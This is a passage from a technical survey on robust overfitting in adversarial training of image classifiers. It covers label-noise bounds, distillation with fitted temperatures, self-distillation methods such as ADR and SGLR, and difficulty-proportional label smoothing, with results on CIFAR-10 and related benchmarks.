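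By late 2026, weight averaging was part of the standard that new methods tried to match. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* compares its fast training method with a benchmark entry called PGD-AT-WA, evidently PGD training with weight averaging. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, PGD-AT-WA was the only method in the main comparison to exceed the new method's AutoAttack accuracy of 50.45%, and it required several times as much computation. Under a second strong attack, the two were almost level, at 50.51% and 50.44%. These figures come from selected checkpoints, so they don't show whether the averaged network would have stayed robust to the end of training.

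## One-hot labels as a source of label noise

Distillation replaces part of each one-hot label with softer probabilities. Dong, Liu and Shang offer a reason this should help. An attack can make an image more ambiguous, for example by making a cat look slightly more like a dog, but the training adversary keeps the clean image's label, which gives the cat class all the probability and so overstates how certain the class is. They treat this mismatch as label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training set, and argue that it explains robust overfitting. Dong, Xu and colleagues had earlier suspected noisy labels mainly on hard images near a class border, whereas the newer account applies to training adversaries in general and gives a lower bound on the noise.

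### The lower bound

In this theory, an image has a true probability for each class, and its true label is one random draw from those probabilities. A blurred photograph, for example, might have probability 0.7 of showing a cat and 0.3 of showing a dog. The label noise $p_e$ of a training set is the share of images whose assigned label differs from the true one.

The total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |P_k - Q_k|$. On average, label noise is at least the distance between the distribution of the assigned labels and the true distribution. Dong, Liu and Shang assume that the clean dataset contains no labelling errors, so its labels follow the clean images' true distributions. An attack shifts an image's true distribution but keeps the assigned label, so the label noise among adversarial training examples is at least the average shift.

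The theorem puts a lower limit on that shift. For training adversaries $D'$ made from $N$ clean images $D$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$p_e(D') \ge \frac{(1-q(D))\,\sigma_m\,\varepsilon}{2L} - \frac{\sigma_M\,\varepsilon^2}{4} - \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

- $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation limit.
- $q(D)$ is the data quality, the average true probability of the assigned class on the clean images. It is 1 if every clean image is unambiguous.
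- $L$ is a limit on how steeply the true probability of the assigned class can change as the image changes.
- $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvature of that probability near the image.
- The last term allows for chance. With 50,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, it is about 0.006.

The first term comes from the slope of the class probability at an ambiguous image. This image lies some distance from the nearest image that certainly belongs to the class, and a smaller $L$ makes that distance longer. The probability is at its maximum at the certain image, so the slope there is zero. Curvature builds up a slope between that image and the ambiguous one, and the attack moves down this slope by $\varepsilon$. The second term corrects for the change in slope during that move.

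If data quality falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the first term doubles. A larger perturbation limit also raises the bound, but only up to $\varepsilon = (1-q)\,\sigma_m / (L\,\sigma_M)$. Beyond that value, the squared term makes the bound fall, so the theorem supports the claim that noise grows with the limit only for small perturbations.

This version assumes an attacker who knows the true probabilities. Real attacks use the network's probabilities, so Dong, Liu and Shang add a second theorem for a network whose probabilities adversarial training has already brought close to the true ones. They prove it by grouping training images that lie near each other and comparing the network's output with the average label in each group. The guarantee is useful only if most groups contain many images.

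### Why a 10% shift counts as 10% wrong labels

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 identical images that certainly show a cat. An attack changes them so that the true probability of a cat falls to 0.9, with the other 0.1 spread evenly over nine classes. The total variation distance between the original and new label distributions is 0.1. Labels drawn from the new distribution would include about 900 cats and 100 examples of other classes, but the training set labels all 1,000 images as cats, so about 100 labels are wrong. Because the attack shifts every image, even a slight shift produces a high rate of label noise. Dong, Liu and Shang apply the same reasoning to real datasets, using images with similar features instead of identical ones.

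Mislabelling 10% of the images at random would produce the same number of errors, but it may affect a network differently. Random mislabelling gives similar images conflicting labels, which a network can fit only by memorising the exceptions. In the example, all the labels agree, so a network that fits them gives the cat class a probability of 1 instead of 0.9. It is overconfident but still makes the best prediction. Accuracy can suffer only if fitting these labels also distorts predictions elsewhere, for instance where attacked cats and attacked dogs come to look alike and their labels conflict.

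Dong, Liu and Shang connect label noise with accuracy by citing earlier findings that label noise makes a trained network depend more on its particular training sample. The bound is about labels and doesn't predict how far robust accuracy will fall.

### Tests of the theory

One experiment used 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images, each attacked once using a robust network that had already been trained. A WRN-28-5, a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and a width factor of 5, was then trained on these fixed images in the ordinary way for 1,000 epochs. The network overfitted markedly when the perturbation limit was 16/255, but not when the images were clean. Since the perturbations were fixed, this overfitting does not require an attack that changes during training. However, it was prominent only when the limit was fairly large, and 16/255 is twice the usual limit.

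Gaussian noise caused no overfitting, even at a size of 80/255. Dong, Liu and Shang conclude that altering inputs causes overfitting only if it distorts the true labels. But noise that large, almost a third of the intensity scale, probably makes some small photographs hard to recognise. If so, the theory would predict label noise there too.

They also varied the perturbation limit and the data quality in adversarial training. To estimate an image's quality, they adversarially trained ten networks and averaged the probabilities these gave to the label of the clean image. Ordinary networks would have been confident about almost every training image. Robust overfitting weakened with smaller perturbations and with higher-quality images, as one would expect from the bound. But the images rated as high quality are those that are easy for robust networks to classify, and Liu and colleagues had also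 found no robust overfitting when they trained on the easiest images. The result therefore can't separate the effect of label noise from that of difficulty. Wei and colleagues' finding that the decline becomes smaller beyond 8/255 is also hard to reconcile with the theory, unless something else limits overfitting at large perturbations.

### A second fall in robust error

When Dong, Liu and Shang trained a WRN-28-5 for much longer than usual at a fixed learning rate of 0.1, robust test error fell, rose and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. Rice and colleagues had seen double descent as networks grew wider, but regarded robust overfitting during training as a separate phenomenon. Dong, Liu and Shang instead interpret robust overfitting as the early part of the epoch-wise double descent curve.

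A medium-sized network's error fell and then rose, while a small network's only fell. In ordinary training, epoch-wise double descent often requires many wrong labels, so Dong, Liu and Shang take its appearance in adversarial training as a sign of hidden label noise. The inference is indirect, because other features of adversarial training might produce the same curve.

In further runs, a second fall also appeared with other architectures, and with learning rates that rose and fell or declined smoothly over 1,000 epochs. When the learning rate dropped sharply at epochs 100 and 500, no second fall appeared within 1,000 epochs, perhaps because the small learning rate delayed it. Most studies of robust overfitting use sharp drops, so training longer is not a practical remedy in their setups.

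### Fitting the targets on attacked validation data

If one-hot labels are wrong for attacked training images, better targets should reduce robust overfitting. The ideal target is the attacked image's true distribution, which nobody knows. Dong, Liu and Shang approximate it by distillation from a robust teacher alone, with a temperature $T$, a weight of $\lambda$ on the teacher's output and $1-\lambda$ on the one-hot label. Chen and colleagues had set $T$ to 2 and $\lambda$ to 0.5. Dong, Liu and Shang's method, KD-AT-Auto, chooses both by minimising the negative log-likelihood on attacked validation images, much as temperature scaling does on clean ones. The negative log-likelihood, or mean cross-entropy, is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. If 70 of 100 similar images show cats and the rest show dogs, predicting a cat with probability 0.7 gives a mean cross-entropy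 of 0.61, while predicting 0.9 gives 0.76. $T$ and $\lambda$ can therefore be fitted on many labelled images without knowing the true distribution of any one of them.

The one-hot part of the target causes a difficulty. If the fit used each validation image's own label there, setting $\lambda$ to 0 would give a perfect score and make the fit useless. Dong, Liu and Shang replace that label with the output of an overfitted network, typically the last checkpoint of a long run of standard adversarial training:

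$$\min_{T,\lambda}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\Big[\lambda\, f_{\mathrm{teacher}}(x'_i;\,T)_{y_i} + (1-\lambda)\, f_{\mathrm{overfitted}}(x'_i;\,T)_{y_i}\Big]$$

Here $f(x'_i;\,T)_{y_i}$ is a network's probability for the label $y_i$ of the attacked image $x'_i$ at temperature $T$. The validation images are attacked with ten-step PGD against the teacher but keep the labels $y_i$ of their clean originals, and such labels are noisy under the theory. The fit therefore cannot recover the true distribution of an attacked image. Instead, it calibrates the targets under attack by adjusting them to how often the original label is correct on new attacked images. Success with this method is therefore better evidence that overconfident targets do harm than that attacked images are ambiguous.

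On CIFAR-10, the fit gave $T = 1.47$ and $\lambda = 0.8$. The effect on the target depends on the teacher's output, as a three-class example shows. The first class is correct, and the last two columns give its target probability.

| Teacher's logits | Fixed ($T=2$, $\lambda=0.5$) | Fitted ($T=1.47$, $\lambda=0.8$) |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

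The fitted target is slightly more confident on the easy image and much less confident on the other two. For the third image, it gives the second class a probability of 0.45, which trains the student to predict a class other than the labeled one. Fixed distillation never does this, because it always gives the labeled class at least half the probability.

### Results with fitted distillation

The table adds fitted distillation to the earlier comparison of standard training and fixed distillation, with the same default settings. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the best checkpoint to the last by 5.93 points with standard training, 2.43 points with fixed distillation and 0.25 points with fitted distillation. Dong, Liu and Shang found similar reductions on other datasets and with other networks and training methods.

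| Setting | Fitted $T$ | Fitted $\lambda$ | Fall, standard (points) | Fall, fixed (points) | Fall, fitted (points) | Last accuracy, fitted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.47 | 0.80 | 5.93 | 2.43 | 0.25 | 48.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.53 | 0.83 | 5.04 | 2.19 | 0.12 | 26.24 |
| TinyImageNet | 1.23 | 0.85 | 1.80 | 0.68 | −0.10 | 18.39 |
| VGG-19 | 1.28 | 0.79 | 3.09 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 44.24 |
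| WRN-28-5 | 1.60 | 0.82 | 6.96 | 2.68 | 0.37 | 51.10 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1.60 | 0.83 | 6.25 | 2.14 | 0.46 | 53.71 |
| TRADES | 1.12 | 0.82 | 2.97 | 1.22 | 0.36 | 48.39 |
| FGSM | 2.18 | 0.78 | 6.57 | 1.21 | 0.36 | 43.75 |

In every setting except TRADES, the last checkpoint with fitted distillation was more robust than the best checkpoint with standard training. Final clean accuracy was up to about one percentage point lower than with fixed distillation. The fitted temperature was always above 1, which suggests that the networks were overconfident on attacked validation images. The same temperature also softens the overfitted network, so it doesn't measure the teacher's overconfidence alone.

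Dong, Liu and Shang then tried a range of temperatures and mixing weights on CIFAR-10. The values that gave the lowest negative log-likelihood on the validation images were also the best at preventing robust overfitting. Within this one method, then, better-calibrated targets went with better robustness. However, changing $\lambda$ also changes how much the student learns from the teacher about related classes, so confidence is not the only thing that varies.

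Calibration applies the same temperature and mixing weight to every image. To test whether this is reasonable, Dong, Liu and Shang blended pairs of images in known proportions, so they knew the true distribution for each blend. The best temperatures for individual images mostly lay between 0.5 and 1.5, and the best mixing weights between 0.5 and 0.7. However, these blends are not adversarial examples, and the values fitted on real data were mostly outside those ranges. The researchers acknowledge that calibration corrects the targets only on average, and that learning the true distribution of each attacked image remains an open problem.

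### Whether the clean labels are certain

The bound gives no information if every clean image is unambiguous, because data quality is then 1, the first term is zero and the rest is negative. The clean images in the 10% example are all unambiguous, so the theorem cannot show that an attack would cause the shift of 0.1 that the example assumes.

The first term can also vanish because the bound uses the curvature in the direction where the true probability bends least. A CIFAR-10 image can change in 3,072 independent directions, and $\sigma_m$ is zero if there is even one in which the probability doesn't bend. The theorem shows how attacks could create label noise under certain conditions, but not how much noise CIFAR-10 contains.

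### What people see at 8/255

An attack of size 8/255 may make an image more ambiguous to people, even though the change is hard to see. In a small test reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated a very robust network. The people's accuracy was on average 25 points lower on the attacked images than on the clean originals. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

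Attacks within the usual limit can thus change what people see. If people would classify the other 7,371 test images correctly with or without an attack, the drop of 25 points on the 2,629 images comes to about 6.6 points over the whole test set, not far below the shift in the 10% example. But the attacks targeted a network with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and attacks on highly robust networks may be especially likely to create visible features of another class. Changes that are less meaningful to people can probably fool a ResNet-18 with a robust accuracy near 50%, so images that people find ambiguous may be much rarer among the training adversaries in most experiments on robust overfitting.

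### Deliberately adding label noise

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) found in *NoiLIn* that adding label noise reduced robust overfitting, the opposite of what we would expect if label noise causes it. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and flipped the labels of a random share of the adversarial examples in each training batch. AutoAttack accuracy at the end of training rose as they increased the share to 30%. Larger shares made training unstable, especially early on, so their method raises the share gradually, whenever robust accuracy on validation images declines.

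This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory. A network can memorise a wrong label that stays the same throughout training, but not one that changes at random from batch to batch. Random flips also average out to a softer target over many batches, as in Stutz and colleagues' experiments.

The flipped labels helped only in the weight updates. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues used them to generate the attacks but trained on the correct labels, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. An attack that moves an image of a cat away from the label "dog" can push it further into the cat class, so the network trains on images that are no longer adversarial.

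### Robust overfitting without label noise

A more basic objection is that robust overfitting can occur even when every label is correct. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) proves this for linear models. Their shorter workshop paper is *Maximizing the robust margin provably overfits on noiseless data*.

In their classification problem, each input has $d$ independent coordinates drawn from a normal distribution, and its label $y$ is the sign of the first coordinate. The other coordinates are irrelevant. The attacker can change each irrelevant coordinate by up to $\epsilon$ but can't touch the first, so no attack can change the true label. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ minimises

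$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\Big(1 + e^{-y_i \langle \theta, x_i\rangle \,+\, \epsilon \sum_{j\ge 2} |\theta_j|}\Big) + \lambda \|\theta\|_2^2$$

The sum over $|\theta_j|$ is the damage from the worst attack, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. If there are enough coordinates, some classifier fits all the training adversaries. In that case, as $\lambda$ approaches zero, the weights grow without limit, the training loss approaches zero and the classifier approaches the one with the largest robust margin. That margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training adversary when all of them are on the correct side. Gradient descent without a penalty approaches the same classifier if run long enough.

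The theorem gives the exact error rates in the limit where $d$ and the number of training examples $n$ grow in a fixed ratio. The formulas are hard to interpret directly, so Donhauser and colleagues evaluated them numerically. The classifier with a penalty had a lower robust error than the one with the largest margin, both in these calculations and in simulations with 1,000 examples. Early stopping also helped in simulations, though the researchers did not prove that it must.

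They also allowed attacks on the first coordinate, which do create wrong labels. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, such an attack can move about 8% of inputs across the true boundary. The robust error was about the same as when attacks couldn't change the true label, so the label noise had little effect in this model.

Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that the classifier with the largest margin does worse because it spreads its weight over more irrelevant coordinates. To push even the hardest training examples away from the boundary, it has to use accidental patterns in those coordinates, and an attacker can change all of them at once. Suppose a classifier has a weight of 0.8 on the first coordinate and irrelevant weights with a Euclidean length of 0.6. If one irrelevant coordinate carries all 0.6, an attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$ can shift the score by 0.06 through it. If 100 coordinates carry 0.06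 each, the attack can shift the score by 0.6 through them.

In this model, the labels don't overstate certainty, because the first coordinate determines the class. Driving the training loss towards zero still harms robustness. Confidence grows as well, but the harm comes from the change in the weights' direction, since enlarging all the weights by the same factor would leave every predicted class unchanged.

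The classification model differs from CIFAR-10 in one important way. The penalty and early stopping lowered its clean error as well as its robust error, whereas clean error in Rice and colleagues' main experiment kept improving slightly as robust error rose. A second model, for linear regression, comes closer. There the robust error under an $\ell_2$ attack is

$$a^2 + (1+\epsilon^2)\,b^2 + \sqrt{\frac{8\epsilon^2}{\pi}\, b^2\,(a^2+b^2)}$$

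where $a$ is the error in the relevant direction and $b$ is the error in the irrelevant ones. The clean error is just $a^2+b^2$. A penalty increases $a$ and reduces $b$. If it changes them from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4, the clean error rises from 0.50 to 0.52, but with $\epsilon = 0.4$ the robust error falls from 0.77 to 0.73. Fitting the training data exactly can therefore be best for clean inputs and still be harmful under attack.

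The proofs rely on a simple formula for the worst attack on a linear model, so they don't extend directly to deep networks. When Donhauser and colleagues trained small neural networks on handwritten 1s and 3s with doubtful images removed, early stopping still improved robust accuracy. Without a penalty, permanently flipping a moderate share of the training labels even lowered their linear classifier's robust error, because the classifier could no longer fit every example and so avoided the largest-margin solution. A well-chosen penalty worked better at every noise level they tried.

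## Soft labels made during training

Fitted distillation removes nearly all of the fall in robust accuracy, but it requires training a robust teacher and an overfitted network beforehand. Letting the network soften its own labels as it trains takes less compute. However, a network that is becoming overconfident may produce overconfident labels and then train on them.

### How ADR builds a label

Wu, Wang and Chen call their method Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification (ADR). They first compared the outputs of an ordinary ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network was less confident when it was wrong and on images from CIFAR-100, most of whose classes were not in its training data. Attacks also changed its outputs much less. The researchers concluded that an image and all its permitted perturbations should share a single soft label.

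The teacher is a moving average of the weights of the network in training, the student. For each batch, ADR works as follows:

1. The teacher classifies the clean images. A temperature $\tau$ softens its probabilities $P_t$.
2. ADR mixes these probabilities with the one-hot label $e_y$, using a mixing weight $\lambda_i$ for each image.
3. The mixed label replaces the one-hot label both in the attack and in the student's weight update.
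4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, with a decay rate of 0.995.

The formulas for the second step are

$$\lambda_i = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\lambda - (P_t^{(\psi)} - P_t^{(y)})\big), \qquad q_i = \lambda_i P_t + (1-\lambda_i)\,e_y$$

where $\psi$ is the class the teacher predicts and $y$ is the true class. If the teacher is right, the difference in brackets is zero. If it is wrong, the label relies less on the teacher.

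Suppose the teacher gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second class is correct, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. The first class leads the correct one by 0.2, so the correction lowers the weight from $\lambda$ to $\lambda_i = 0.6$, and the label becomes 0.30, 0.58 and 0.12. Without the correction, the label would be 0.40, 0.44 and 0.16, which only narrowly favours the correct class. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, the uncorrected label would favour the first class, at 0.475 against 0.335. The correction, which fitted distillation lacks, prevents this for any teacher output as long as $\lambda$ is below 1.

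Both settings follow cosine schedules during training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, $\lambda$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 as the teacher improves. The temperature falls from 2.5 to 2 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to 1 on CIFAR-100, so that the labels show more of what the teacher has learned about related classes.

The final temperature matters because the teacher and student learn from each other. If the teacher gives the true class of a two-class image a probability of 0.80 at temperature 1, then with $\lambda$ at 0.95 the label gives that class 0.81. At temperature 2, the label gives it 0.68. If the student matched its labels exactly and the teacher caught up each time, repeated rounds at temperature 1 would gradually approach the one-hot label, while at temperature 2 they would settle near 0.55. Real training doesn't follow either path exactly, since the teacher sees clean images and the student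 sees attacked ones. But on CIFAR-100, where the temperature ends at 1, ADR seems to slow the growth of confidence more than it limits how high confidence gets.

### What ADR does to the decline

The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for a ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Method | Best (%) | Last (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 48.81 | 43.19 | 5.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard with ADR | 50.38 | 47.18 | 3.20 |
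| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 50.10 | 48.17 | 1.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with ADR | 51.02 | 50.40 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 24.95 | 19.66 | 5.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard with ADR | 26.87 | 24.23 | 2.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 24.71 | 23.78 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES with ADR | 26.42 | 25.15 | 1.27 |
| TinyImageNet | Standard | 18.06 | 15.86 | 2.20 |
| TinyImageNet | Standard with ADR | 19.46 | 18.83 | 0.63 |

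ADR improved both the best and last checkpoints in every comparison, but with standard adversarial training it removed only about half of the drop in robustness between them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On both datasets, the last checkpoint with ADR was less robust than the best checkpoint without it, so training with ADR there still requires early stopping.

With TRADES on CIFAR-100, the fall in robust accuracy grew by 0.34 points, and clean accuracy also dropped, from 56.54% at the best checkpoint to 54.42% at the last. The larger fall may be due to chance. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 points for both standard training and ADR, and comparing two falls combines the noise of four such measurements. There is little doubt about the higher peak, because average accuracy under 100-step PGD in the same runs rose from 52.60% with standard training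 to 54.91% with ADR.

Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for the gains, because AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients. Wu, Wang and Chen also checked that PGD accuracy fell to zero as they enlarged the perturbation limit, and that it hardly changed after 16 steps.

They also tested fixed temperatures and mixing weights. A fairly large mixing weight gave the best robustness, while a smaller one with a temperature of 3 gave the best clean accuracy. Changing both settings during training improved robustness further. The best values differ between datasets, and the researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they have no automatic way to choose them.

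Wu, Wang and Chen describe their networks as well calibrated but did not report an expected calibration error (ECE). Their evidence is histograms of entropy, in which ADR generally gave higher entropy than standard adversarial training on clean images, attacked images and images from CIFAR-100. These results confirm that ADR lowers confidence, but not that it improves calibration.

### Softer labels or averaged weights

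ADR's teacher is already an averaged network, so one can use it as the final network instead of the student and compare the gain from the labels with the gain from averaging. The figures are again AutoAttack accuracies for checkpoints chosen by early stopping.

| Dataset | Network | Standard (%) | Averaging only (%) | ADR only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 48.81 | 49.93 | 50.38 | 50.85 |
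| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | 52.12 | 53.97 | 53.25 | 54.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 24.95 | 26.27 | 26.87 | 27.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | 28.45 | 30.22 | 29.35 | 30.46 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | 18.06 | 19.30 | 19.46 | 20.23 |
| TinyImageNet | WRN-34-10 | 20.76 | 22.77 | 21.85 | 23.01 |

On the ResNet-18, the softer labels added 0.9 to 1.2 points beyond averaging alone. On the wide network they added less than 0.3 points, so averaging alone gave nearly all of the combined gain. The researchers reused the ResNet-18's temperatures and mixing weights for the wide network, and better settings might have helped. The table covers only the best checkpoints, so it shows how much each method contributed to peak robustness but not how much each helped prevent the decline.

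The overlap also affects ADR's comparison with distillation. On CIFAR-100, Wu, Wang and Chen list ADR at 28.50% and RSLAD, the best of three distillation methods, at 26.70%. The 28.50% comes from combining ADR with weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). ADR alone reached 26.87%, almost the same as RSLAD. Its clear advantage is that it takes less compute. It needs no earlier training run, and it adds one forward pass through the teacher to each update, which raised the time per epoch for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 81 to 83 seconds.

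### Averaging predictions instead of weights

*Soften to Defend* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured confidence on test images during standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. As training went on, the network became more confident in both its correct and wrong predictions, on clean and attacked images. The ECE on attacked images rose rapidly, so overconfidence on attacked test inputs grows during adversarial training.

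Their remedy, Self-Guided Label Refinement (SGLR), assumes that predictions from the middle of training are better calibrated than later ones. It keeps a running average $\tilde p$ of the network's predictions and mixes it into the label:

$$\tilde p \leftarrow \alpha\,\tilde p + (1-\alpha)\big[\lambda f_\theta(x) + (1-\lambda) f_\theta(x')\big], \qquad q = r\,\tilde p + (1-r)\,e_y$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $x'$ is the training adversary and $r$ is the smoothing level. Temporal ensembling also averages predictions, but only on clean images, and uses the average in a penalty.

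| Dataset and base method | Best without SGLR (%) | Last without SGLR (%) | Best with SGLR (%) | Last with SGLR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 47.7 | 40.2 | 51.2 | 50.2 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 49.0 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 50.1 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 22.7 | 18.1 | 27.5 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 24.6 | 23.4 | 27.1 | 26.4 |

On a ResNet-18 with standard training, SGLR reduced the fall in AutoAttack accuracy from 7.5 points to 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 4.6 to 0.8 on CIFAR-100. On a wider network, it reduced the fall from 5.6 points to 2.0. In the SGLR paper's comparison, temporal ensembling has the same fall as SGLR, from a slightly lower peak, but its figures match the ones that Dong, Xu and colleagues had published, so they probably don't come from a new run under the same conditions.

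At a smoothing level of 0.2, uniform label smoothing gives the true class 0.82 on every image. SGLR worked best at the same level, where it gives the true class 0.8 plus a fifth of that class's average predicted probability, or 0.92 if the average is 0.6. SGLR's labels are therefore more confident for any image whose average is above 0.1, which presumably includes most of them. Yet AutoAttack accuracy still fell by almost four points with uniform smoothing. If low confidence in the labels were what prevents robust overfitting, uniform smoothing should have done better.

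Too much smoothing lowered SGLR's accuracy. At temperature 1, raising the smoothing level from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced clean accuracy from 83.5% to 69.1% and robust accuracy from 54.9% to 48.3%. ADR gives its teacher even more weight by the end of training, apparently without such losses, perhaps because it corrects the mixing weight when the teacher is wrong. Small differences between SGLR's settings mean little, because robust accuracy ranged from 43.7% to 45.8% even at a smoothing level of zero, where the labels are one-hot and the temperature should have no effect.

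Another experiment replaced 40% of the training labels with random ones. With one-hot labels, the network eventually fitted almost all of them. With SGLR, training accuracy stayed below the share of labels left untouched, and test accuracy kept rising. So a network's own average predictions can stop it from memorising labels that are inconsistent with its other training images.

SGLR is also one of the few remedies for which the researchers reported calibration under attack:

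| Attack | Standard, best | Standard, last | SGLR, best | SGLR, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Square Attack | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

SGLR prevented the large late rise in ECE under both attacks. Under Square Attack, however, its best checkpoint was much worse calibrated than the best checkpoint of standard training, probably because it was underconfident. Square Attack is usually weaker than PGD, so accuracy would be higher while the softened confidence stays about the same, though this explanation can't be confirmed from the ECE. Yu, Li and colleagues conclude that the network is still not well calibrated.

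### The Mean Teacher penalty

Zhang, Gao and colleagues, in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, leave the one-hot labels alone and soften the network's output through a penalty. They borrowed Mean Teacher, a method from semi-supervised learning in which the teacher is again a moving average of the student's weights. The loss for one image is

$$\ell\big(f_s(x+\delta), y\big) + w\,\big\|f_s(x+\delta) - f_t(x)\big\|_2^2$$

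where $f_s$ is the student and $f_t$ the teacher. The penalty starts at the first drop in the learning rate, and its weight $w$ then rises gradually to 30. The teacher becomes the final network.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the best AutoAttack accuracy rose from 46.96% to 50.75%. At the last checkpoint, the gap between training and test robust accuracy fell from 42.05 to 17.41 points. A narrower gap does not by itself mean that robust accuracy dropped less between the best and last checkpoints. Applying the penalty from the first epoch shrank the gap further, to 13.23 points, but AutoAttack accuracy was only 49.63% and clean accuracy fell from 83.56% to 79.46%.

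Their ablations most clearly separate the effects of softening and averaging. Just after the learning rate dropped, the averaged teacher was much more robust than a student trained without averaging. By the end of training the student had caught up, and its gap between training and test images was almost the same as the teacher's. An earlier experiment used no averaging, replacing the teacher with the network's own current output on the clean image. The penalty still narrowed the gap and raised robust test accuracy, though it lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Averaging therefore helps the network reach high robustness sooner, while the penalty accounts for most of the reduction in overfitting.

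The next table compares the three methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using AutoAttack.

| Method | What it softens | Source of the softer target | Standard, best (%) | Method, best (%) | Method, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | Label | Averaged weights, clean image | 48.81 | 50.38 | 47.18 |
| SGLR | Label | Averaged predictions, clean and attacked images | 47.7 | 51.2 | 50.2 |
| Mean Teacher | Output, by a penalty | Averaged weights, clean image | 46.96 | 50.75 | Not reported |

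Different baselines account for much of why Mean Teacher and SGLR appear to gain about twice as much as ADR. ADR reached 50.85% with the averaged network, so all three methods peak within half a point of each other. They also need about the same amount of extra computation, one forward pass per update, although SGLR has to store average predictions and the other two a second set of weights.

ADR leaves an unusually large part of the fall in robust accuracy. One possible reason is that its teacher averages the student's weights over a short period. At a decay rate of 0.995, the contribution of old weights halves in about a third of an epoch, so the teacher soon overfits along with the student. Mean Teacher's rate of 0.999 makes this period five times as long, and Zhang, Gao and colleagues found that slower decay narrowed the gap and improved robustness. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation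 on ADR.

### Softening the labels of hard images

In 2025, Wei and colleagues still saw no unified explanation for why softer labels both raise peak robustness and reduce robust overfitting. Work from 2026 supports an explanation based on which images get the softer labels.

Lee and colleagues developed their finding about hard images into difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS). For the first 90 epochs, it records how often the network misclassifies each clean training image. It then rescales these counts to a difficulty $s_i$ from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest, and gives the true class a probability of

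$$\lambda_i = 1 - (1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

The other classes share the remaining probability equally. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the true class gets a probability of 0.5 for the hardest image and 0.8 for an image of difficulty 0.4, and the easiest image keeps its one-hot label.

Lee and colleagues compared DPLS with uniform smoothing on a WRN-28-10, keeping the average label softness similar. They tested the networks with adaptive auto attack, a strong attack that adapts its starting points.

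| Dataset | Standard (%) | Uniform smoothing (%) | DPLS (%) | Average true-class probability, uniform and DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.80 | 51.99 | 54.03 | 0.900 and 0.897 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.36 | 27.67 | 29.33 | 0.900 and 0.862 |
| SVHN | 35.20 | 38.44 | 42.01 | 0.900 and 0.940 |
| STL-10 | 33.12 | 32.05 | 34.75 | 0.800 and 0.788 |

On CIFAR-10, DPLS gained 2.23 points and uniform smoothing gained 0.19, although their labels were almost equally soft on average. DPLS doesn't use a teacher or any information about related classes, which leaves the choice of images as the explanation for the difference. The SVHN result needs some caution, because accuracy under PGD rose from 52.88% to 76.53%, far more than under the stronger attack. The researchers suspect gradient masking.

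DPLS also improves when combined with stochastic weight averaging (SWA). In a separate comparison with 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, DPLS reached 53.98% alone and 55.91% with SWA. Chen and colleagues' recipe of distillation with SWA reached 53.49%. The comparison has no result for SWA alone, so it doesn't show how much the gains from DPLS and SWA overlap.

An ablation shows that the labels of the hardest images contribute little to robust accuracy. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the hardest image's label gives all ten classes the same probability, so it carries no information. Robust accuracy was still 53.92%, close to the best result of 54.29% at $\lambda = 0.3$. Clean accuracy fell more, from 87.19% with standard training to 85.20%.

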